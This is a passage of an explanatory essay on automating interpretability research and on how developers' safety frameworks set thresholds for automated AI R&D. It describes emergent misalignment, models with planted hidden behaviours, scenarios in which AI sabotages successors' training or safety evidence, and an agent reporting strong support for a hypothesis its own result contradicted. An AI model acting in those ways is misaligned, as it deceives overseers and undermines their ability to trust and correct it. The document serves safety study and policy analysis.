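# Automated interpretability research and the danger thresholds for AI research automation

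## Interpretability research, research agents and why automated AI research is feared

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of a neural network by examining the computations inside it. The field exists because engineers write the procedure by which a network learns but don't specify what it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can tell how the network works just by reading those numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think the gap matters for safety because tests of outward behaviour can miss a model that has learned to deceive.

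Developers now want AI systems to do much of this work, but they also count automating AI research and development (AI R&D, the research and engineering used to build and improve AI systems) among the dangers they have promised to guard against. Whether these two positions are compatible depends on what interpretability research involves, and one project gives a fair idea of that.

### A project from question to result

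Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained it a little further, on a small set of examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious responses in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers published an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about car maintenance. When they then asked the model for quick ways to make money, its reply suggested robbing a bank. None of the training examples concerned robbery, so the cause had to lie in how the examples changed the model internally.

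The raw insides are hard to read. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word), and any one number in the list tends to respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations, h, as a sum of a few of them:

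h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, the z in front of it measures how active that feature is on the token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild h accurately while keeping almost every z at zero. Many of the resulting directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a tone of voice. OpenAI's dictionary held 2.1 million directions.

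Next came the search. Wang and colleagues ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They kept 1,000. A rise in activity shows only that a feature and a behaviour go together, so they then intervened. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of one feature's direction to its activations:

h ← h + αd

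A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Researchers call this steering. The team steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates, capped the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that had the strongest effect on the misbehaviour.

They looked at the documents that most activated each of the ten features to find out what it stood for. The most powerful one responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation of a villain, because a villain is likely to give bad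 advice, and the model then takes on the villain's other behavior too.

When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test. A developer monitoring the feature would have had a warning that the test did not give. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case because they knew which behaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and compared models separated by only brief training.

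Other researchers have since repeated the core of the project. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used four freely downloadable models and autoencoders that other groups had already trained, so they did not have to train their own. As a control, on three of the models they compared the features they had picked for their meaning with features drawn at random from the same list, which contained the features that fine-tuning had shifted most. Steering with the random features produced coherent misbehaviour in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Only about one in five of the chosen features worked, and a feature's place in the activity ranking did not predict whether it would. The ranking can therefore identify candidates, but someone still has to test each one by steering with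 it.

### Research agents

People did, or at least decided on, nearly everything in the OpenAI project, and human time limits how much of this kind of work can be done. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2.1 million features would take 350,000 hours, or about 175 years of full-time work. That would cover one layer of one model, and developers release new models every few months.

Part of the work is already easy to automate. In what Barez and colleagues call the classical pipeline, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a guess at the feature's meaning. A second model uses the guess to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the guess is scored by how well the predictions match the measured activity. This process scales to millions of features, but the models only repeat an experiment that people designed once.

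A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments with tools over many steps, with little human direction. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Their agent studies circuits, which are groups of a network's components that together carry out one task, such as working out which person a sentence refers to. People choose the task and supply the list of components. The agent then studies each component in rounds. In each round it reads the results of the last experiments, writes down three to five hypotheses, chooses the next experiments and gives its reasons. In one common experiment, it replaces a component's output with that component's output on a different sentence and measures how much the model's answer changes. The agent took an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls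 to settle on a description of a component.

Other designs split the work among several agents. *Mechanist* (2026) presents a system in which an orchestrator assigns tasks to separate agents for forming hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and revising the plan. The experiment agent can use a library of 32 interpretability methods.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task that resembles the middle of the OpenAI project. It gives an agent a concept and a ready-made dictionary of 131,072 features from one of Google's open models, and asks for the single feature that best represents the concept. If the concept is the Portuguese language, a careful agent writes some sentences in Portuguese and others in English about Portuguese, to tell a feature for the language from a feature for the topic. The agent sees which features respond, revises its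 sentences and submits one answer, which the benchmark then checks partly by steering. Current agents still choose worse features than human experts did.

Developers want such agents partly because human time is scarce and partly because interpretability suits them unusually well. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, ready-made tools exist, and an agent can test many of its claims by switching off part of the network and observing the effect. The agent also avoids the delays of biology experiments, which may have to wait for cells to grow.

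The third reason is that safety research will fall behind if it stays at human speed while the rest of AI development accelerates. Anthropic gives this as its reason for automating research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI agents already do a large part of the ordinary work of building AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

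### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Most frameworks are voluntary, although California and the European Union now require or expect large developers to have a similar policy.

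Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Safeguards across the industry include protecting the model from theft and restricting what users can get it to do. Several frameworks also commit the developer to halt deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

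METR found that three dangers were the most common in these documents. Two of them, biological weapons and cyberattacks, concern what a malicious person could do with a model. The third is automated AI R&D, which METR describes as models speeding up AI development "by automating research at an expert-human level". This ability is a concern even if no malicious user is involved. Six of the twelve frameworks listed it in some form, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

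People fear that automating AI research could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the research even better. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this loop could compress years of progress into months, leaving society too little time to adapt and people with less control over the systems. The group, which includes scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Pistillo and colleagues argue that people could lose control even without an intelligence explosion, because an agent with the wrong goals working in the research process could pass those goals on to its successors.

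Computer scientists theorised about AI systems that would design better successors long before the frameworks made this a risk to plan for. In its 2023 framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned of a model that improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and gains capability faster than people can react. Chan and colleagues also note that automated research could speed up safety work, which is what developers hope interpretability agents will do.

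### The argument

Put the hope and the fear side by side and an awkward argument follows.

1. Interpretability research is machine learning research.
2. An agent that does interpretability research autonomously, at a professional level, can do other AI research at about that level.
3. Safety frameworks treat that ability as crossing a capability threshold.
4. A safety purpose does not change this.

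Therefore a capable interpretability agent crosses the very threshold that it was meant to help with.

The OpenAI project shows why someone would accept premise 1. To explain one behaviour, the team fine-tuned dozens of models, trained a large autoencoder, wrote automatic graders and ran thousands of generations at different steering strengths. People who build AI products routinely do the same kinds of work. Tan and colleagues state that understanding the resulting models is another part of AI research and development.

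Premise 2 is that the skills an agent uses to choose a good experiment, get the code to run and read the result correctly will also serve it elsewhere in AI research. An experiment at Anthropic makes this easy to believe but does not establish it. The company set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an alignment problem and gave each one a workspace, a forum shared with the others, storage for its code and a server that scored its ideas. It suggested that one copy start from interpretability tools and another from reweighting the training data. These two copies differed only in the suggestion they received, but that does not show that either was good at both jobs, and premise 2 requires them to be about equally good at both.

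The support for premise 3 is textual. METR's explanation refers to automating research at the level of a human expert, and "professional level" in premise 2 is meant to match that. Whether it does depends on each framework's exact wording, which differs a good deal from one framework to another.

Premise 4 rests on how the frameworks define capability thresholds, which is mostly by what a model can do. An agent that could improve a training run still has that ability when it is given a harmless task, such as explaining features. Someone who rejects this premise has to say what else about the agent's situation would make it less dangerous.

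Under this conclusion, a developer with such an agent would have to apply the same safeguards to it as to any other model able to automate AI research, and halt if those safeguards were not ready. Models with that ability are among those whose internals developers most want to examine, so the restrictions would limit use of the agent just when developers needed it.

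## What the thresholds for automated AI research say

Premise 3 of that argument depends on how developers have worded their thresholds. They have used two main kinds of test. Under a substitution test, AI crosses the threshold if it could do the work of specified human researchers, such as one junior employee or a whole research staff. Under a rate test, AI crosses the threshold if it has sped up AI progress by a given factor, such as two or five.

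A company could meet one of the two thresholds without meeting the other. Models that could replace every junior researcher might barely change the pace of progress if experiments still had to wait for computer chips. Similarly, an interpretability agent does researchers' work by definition, but it speeds up AI progress only if its findings help someone build a stronger model.

### Anthropic's thresholds up to February 2026

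Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company watched for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require stronger safeguards, and it kept the test only as a checkpoint for further evaluation. It added a threshold for AI research in the same revision, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It did so because it feared that progress would outpace its ability to evaluate new risks.

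In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of its use. Because AI R&D-4 required full automation, a model that did most of a junior researcher's work but needed a colleague to get it unstuck every few days would not have qualified.

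The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. For AI R&D-4, the safeguards were protection against theft of the model and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most pressing risks from a model with the wrong goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

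On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would rely less on such judgement. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole framework, and the current version has no entry-level test.

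### Anthropic's current test

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version on 6 November, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

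Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could endanger international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because models are probably strongest there, their ability is easier to assess there than in other fields, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on the dangers in the other fields.

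One test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify, even if Anthropic hadn't replaced anyone. Replacing the whole staff is much harder than replacing one junior researcher, and the models would fall short if there were one specialty they couldn't handle.

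The other is a rate test, and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
- The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
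- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The words "or expect" let Anthropic meet the threshold based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models.

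### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" as getting as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at the baseline. Its example starts from a year in which computing power grows 3 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. A second such year multiplies the result by 9 again, so two years of progress come to

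9 × 9 = 9² = 81.

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would therefore achieve an 81-fold scale-up in one year, because it would fit two years of ninefold growth into one (9 × 9). In general, if the baseline factor is g per year and progress runs r times as fast, the scale-up in one year is g to the power r.

In the same example, if AI sped up only the work on algorithms, computing power would still triple each year, because chips and power stations would take as long to build as before. For the overall pace to double, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast.

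Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of that. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and one can see why with a made-up but reasonable rule. Say that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the research work done, because the extra work competes for the same computing power and the easiest ideas go first. Twice the work then gives 1.41 times the algorithmic pace, and the year's scale-up is

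3 × 3^1.41 ≈ 14.

That is about 1.2 times the baseline pace. Under the same rule, tripling the algorithmic pace would take nine times the research work. Extra research work may speed up progress more or less than this square root rule predicts, but a company can report that its researchers get twice as much done and still be far from this threshold.

In version 3.0, Anthropic referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some people took to mean doubled productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1, in April 2026.

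Version 3.4 also clarified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the yearly scale-up would have dropped from 9 to 3 without AI tools, but AI research agents hold it at 9. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the agents, since 3² = 9, but no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend may well continue at the same pace, with the gains from AI making up for losses elsewhere, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

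### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline is the researchers' situation in 2024, so help that has become routine since then still counts. Like a substitution test, High compares the model with a human role, but it is easier to meet because the model has to be as useful as an additional colleague and need not be able to replace an existing one.

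OpenAI intends High as an early sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the next level.

That next level, Critical, is a model capable of fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which is a substitution test with the bar set above human level. The lagging indicator is a rate test. AI must bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace must last for several months. OpenAI's example is a new generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

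Because growth compounds, OpenAI's fivefold threshold is much higher than Anthropic's twofold one. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a ninefold scale-up per year, five years of progress in one would be a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000, compared with 81 for two years of progress in one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations and Anthropic counts overall capabilities, but a company whose progress was accelerating steadily would pass Anthropic's rate test long before OpenAI's.

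### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also has one test of each kind. The rate test, called the acceleration level, is met when the use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, with no multiple specified. The substitution test, called the automation level, is met when a model can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the automation level than for the acceleration level. It also reviews a written safety case before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

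### What a developer must do after a crossing

Crossing most thresholds leads to safeguards and paperwork. For High self-improvement, the only specific requirement OpenAI lists is security controls at its High standard. For High cybersecurity, it also lists safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against a model acting on wrong goals. OpenAI's general rules supply some of what is missing for self-improvement. They ban deployment without sufficient safeguards, as they do for biological weapons, and require a report on safeguards against misalignment for every model at High. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates High for self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card.

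The exception is the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The length of the halt therefore depends on how soon OpenAI can write an adequate standard. The same clause applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical but has still released them, with what it describes as its strongest safeguards so far.

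OpenAI may also relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for the automated R&D threshold include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic assessments of its models' tendencies, with interpretability playing a meaningful part, so automated interpretability research could help supply one of the safeguards for the threshold. Anthropic also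 aims for its internal testing to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of that goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as completed in October 2026.

The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither outside users nor thieves, including those backed by leading states, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. It does not commit to meeting these standards if other developers do not.

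It does commit to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
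- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Between these two cases, when the field is crowded and uneven, Anthropic may continue, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. In all cases, it must publish a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

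These duties apply to a model, but the rate test measures the pace of a whole company. Zinner points out that in the same week Anthropic declared the threshold met, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it.

### Whose research counts

None of these thresholds mentions interpretability, so one has to work out from the wording whether an agent that does interpretability research would count.

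AI R&D-4 was the most favourable to premise 3 because Anthropic specified an entry-level researcher but no research subject. There would have been a good case that an agent qualified if it could fully replace a junior member of an interpretability team.

Under version 3.4, replacing that team is necessary to meet the substitution test but far from sufficient. The test covers the entire set of research scientists and engineers, including those who work on interpretability. Models that could do all the other work but not interpretability would therefore fall short, as would an agent that could do only interpretability. The rate test measures the effect on AI capabilities, regardless of the research subject, so a thousand interpretability agents whose findings never improved a model would contribute nothing toward meeting it.

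OpenAI's High level refers to every OpenAI researcher. That includes the people who found the toxic persona feature, but an assistant useful only to them would not be enough. It is less clear whether a superhuman interpretability researcher would reach the Critical level. Read literally, the level would cover it, because it is a superhuman research-scientist agent. But OpenAI equates Critical with fully automated AI R&D, which suggests the whole range of research. OpenAI defines the category as the ability to accelerate AI research, "including to increase the system's own capability". The word "including" implies that some research with other purposes also counts, but this does not settle whether automating interpretability alone would be enough.

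Google DeepMind's automation level is the only one that depends on the purpose of the researchers' work. Because it refers to teams focused on improving AI capabilities, an agent that could replace only an interpretability team would not reach it. But an agent that could also do the work of a capabilities team would reach it, even if Google used the agent only for interpretability.

Anthropic has withdrawn the wording that best supported premise 3. Most of the current substitution tests require much more than professional skill in one branch of AI research, and the rate tests require an effect that interpretability research may or may not have.

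None of the three developers exempts a model from a threshold because its work is meant to make AI safer. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that it uses only internally, if they substantially advance the state of the art, and makes no distinction by task. The nearest thing to an exemption is that Anthropic and OpenAI relax the safeguard requirements for particular users, without changing how they assess the model. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it would rely on access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive testing it required before general release. OpenAI accepts, as one possible argument that a safeguard is adequate, that the people with access will not use the model harmfully.

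Two other parts of Anthropic's policy could apply to an interpretability agent sooner than the automated R&D threshold. One is a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. Anthropic expects it to apply first to AI used extensively inside AI companies, where the AI might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Interpretability agents produce that kind of evidence. Once the threshold applies, Anthropic plans to describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

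The other is a reporting duty that depends on how a model is used. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover certain unreleased models, including at least any that it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the subject. A model that ran thousands of interpretability projects without human direction would belong in the next report, along with test results, safeguards and a risk analysis, even if it had crossed no threshold. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed in public. It does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", and depending on how it reads those terms, an agent whose results a person approved once a week might not be covered.

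### Were the thresholds moved, and do they come too late?

The timing of Anthropic's revisions invites suspicion. It dropped the entry-level test two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out having crossed the threshold. Version 3.4, which excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, took effect on 8 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by 15 July, a week later, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

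Anthropic explains the changes by saying that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize" and that the July revision addressed a question raised in discussion. Its answer is reasonable if the danger is a feedback loop, since progress at a constant pace is not runaway progress. It is less convincing if the danger is that AI does research people no longer understand or control, because that could happen at any pace. Anthropic's November announcement shows that the revision did not put the threshold out of reach.

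Anthropic changed what happens after a threshold is crossed more than it changed any wording. Before 2026 it had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the same document that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This weakens the last step of the argument about interpretability agents, because a crossing without adequate safeguards would once have meant a halt at Anthropic and now does so only in the two situations described above.

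The complaint that the thresholds come too late applies most directly to the rate tests. Zinner explains that by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research that produced the models tested is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. OpenAI itself calls its rate test a lagging indicator. One remedy is to let a developer act on expectations, but this makes the decision hard for anyone else to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

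Substitution tests can give advance warning, because a developer can examine a model's abilities before the model has changed anything. They give less warning when the test is whether models could replace an entire research staff, since models would probably be doing most of the work well before they could do all of it. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. OpenAI's High level is already roughly this kind of threshold, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, finds that it is not set too high, because models below it are not frightening in this respect. The same critic objects that OpenAI has not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had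 one.

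## How much of interpretability research AI agents can do

Premise 2 of the argument is about an agent that does interpretability research autonomously and at a professional level. Agents already do parts of this research without help, so whether such an agent exists depends on which parts it would have to take over. There are roughly four degrees of autonomy, depending on how much people still decide:

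1. Describing features one at a time. People design one experiment, and a model repeats it for feature after feature. The model has to spot what a set of passages has in common. Its descriptions are good if they let someone predict how the features will behave on new text.
2. Running an experiment that a human designed. People set the question and the method, and the agent works out the details, gets the code to run and interprets the result. A fair test needs questions whose answers the agent could not have remembered and a check it could not see.
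3. Improving a method against a fixed score. People choose a number that stands for success, and the agent searches for ways to raise it. The agent needs ideas as well as engineering skill, but it can rely on the score to find out whether an idea worked. The improvement should persist on tests the agent was not optimising for, and any human competitors should get the same chance to try again.
4. Choosing questions and carrying a project to a defensible finding. The agent has to decide what is worth asking, what evidence would settle it, when to abandon an approach and when the work is done. No fixed score covers these decisions, so the best evidence is a verdict from experts who know the subject well enough to find the holes in the result.

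The OpenAI project on emergent misalignment involved all four kinds of work. The team described what the ten strongest features stood for, ran an experiment that someone could have handed over with instructions (steering GPT-4o with 1,000 candidate features), and improved a score by training an autoencoder to rebuild activations more accurately. They also had to suspect that a few features might explain the misbehaviour, and decide when the evidence was good enough. An agent could be excellent at the first three kinds of work and still never produce an explanation like theirs.

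### Describing features

Automated interpretability began with describing parts of a network. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a language model to explain single neurons, a network's basic units. Haklay and colleagues report that many later systems also leave people to choose the experiments. MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead designs its own experiments and uses the results to revise its hypotheses.

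Some newer systems still describe one feature at a time but revise each description as they go. Most of these look only at what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that also describes how the feature affects the model's output. The agent gets the detailed feedback needed to improve a description, which earlier methods lacked. A feature's effect can differ from what its activating inputs suggest. When Vetter and colleagues repeated the persona experiment, only about one in five of the features they had picked for their meaning changed the model's behaviour as expected.

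Models can therefore do this work at a scale people can't match, but a plausible description of a feature doesn't establish what the feature does.

### Experiments on an assigned question

On their feature-finding benchmark, Tan and colleagues ran ten agents on 20 concepts, three times each, and graded every choice of feature in three ways. One grade measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads texts that express the concept, compared with the feature an expert chose. Another measures how well it separates those texts from similar ones without the concept. The last comes from steering:

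steering score = 100 × (T_feature − max(T_none, T_random)) / 4

Each T is an average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the model's output expresses the concept. T_feature comes from steering with the chosen feature, T_none from not steering, and T_random from steering equally strongly in a random direction. T_random is a control, since any large disturbance will change the output. If the score calculated from these ratings is negative, it counts as zero.

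The experts' features averaged 85.6 over the three grades, and those of the best agent, which ran on the model Kimi K3, averaged 65.8. Agents came close to the experts at separating texts, with a best score of 92.9 against 98.9, but in steering the best agent scored only 31.5 against 57.8. The steering comparison is slightly uneven because Tan and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to keep the output coherent but used a preset strength for the experts' features.

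Several agents designed a good experiment and then misread the results. In one of its searches for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. The same model read its results correctly when it was looking for a feature for cats. It found a candidate that responded strongly to sentences about cats and even more strongly to "copycat killer", concluded that the feature was detecting the letters c-a-t, rejected it and found the right one.

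These tasks are narrow. People had already picked the concepts and trained the dictionaries, and the tasks covered two layers of one fairly small model.

Circuit analysis gives an agent more freedom, but Haklay and colleagues found that good results there can be misleading. Their agent did reasonably well when they compared its explanations with those in published studies of six circuits. The same model did about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results and no way to run more experiments, so any benefit from letting the agent design its own experiments did not show up in the scores.

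Another problem was that the agent could recall published results instead of discovering them. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about this circuit, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. This was not apparent from its research. While analysing the circuit, it did not mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and got some things wrong. On another circuit, it showed no sign of recalling the publication but still guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

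To find out how far the agent depended on memory, they corrupted its data. For each experiment, it received

(1 − α) × the real result + α × a shuffled result.

Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was using its data. An agent that was only reciting from memory would have done equally well at any α. Below 0.7, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible through the noise.

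The published answers aren't always right either. One study had labelled a component as attending to the previous token (a word or word fragment), but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts and found that the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them, so an agent that reported this correctly would have lost marks for contradicting the published answer.

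The researchers therefore tried a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On all five circuits they tested, the agent's groupings of components were on average better than random groupings but worse than the human experts'. I trust this result more than the agreement with published papers, because an agent can pass this test by remembering the literature only if the literature is correct.

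Rerunning an agent's code can expose errors that aren't apparent from its report. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted ten replications of published interpretability findings and ten open-ended interpretability projects. In one replication, on the same Mary-and-John task, an agent isolated the circuit it had found and measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name the circuit kept. The result was −4.2%, meaning that the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion.

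More than 90% of the projects examined had at least one reproducibility problem, but that figure includes ten projects by human researchers, so it is not a failure rate for agents alone.

Audits of models with planted flaws avoid the memory problem, because the experimenters know the answer and the literature doesn't contain it. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. An investigator agent questions the model, uses its tools and names the behaviour. Agents succeeded most often with tools that examine only a model's outputs. Interpretability tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but those models were the easiest to audit.

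Similarly, Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, a newer tool for examining a model's activations, gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. An agent can thus be a good auditor while doing little or no interpretability research. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally, since experimenters plant behaviours by narrow fine-tuning and the results can vary a good deal with how they do it.

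### Improving a method against a score

Agents do much better when they have a numerical score to improve. The most thorough demonstration comes from safety research outside interpretability, where agents had to change how models behave but didn't have to explain anything inside them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs).

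They assigned five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and had about half an hour on one processor to train a small model with it. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score where all five agents could see it. This went on for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

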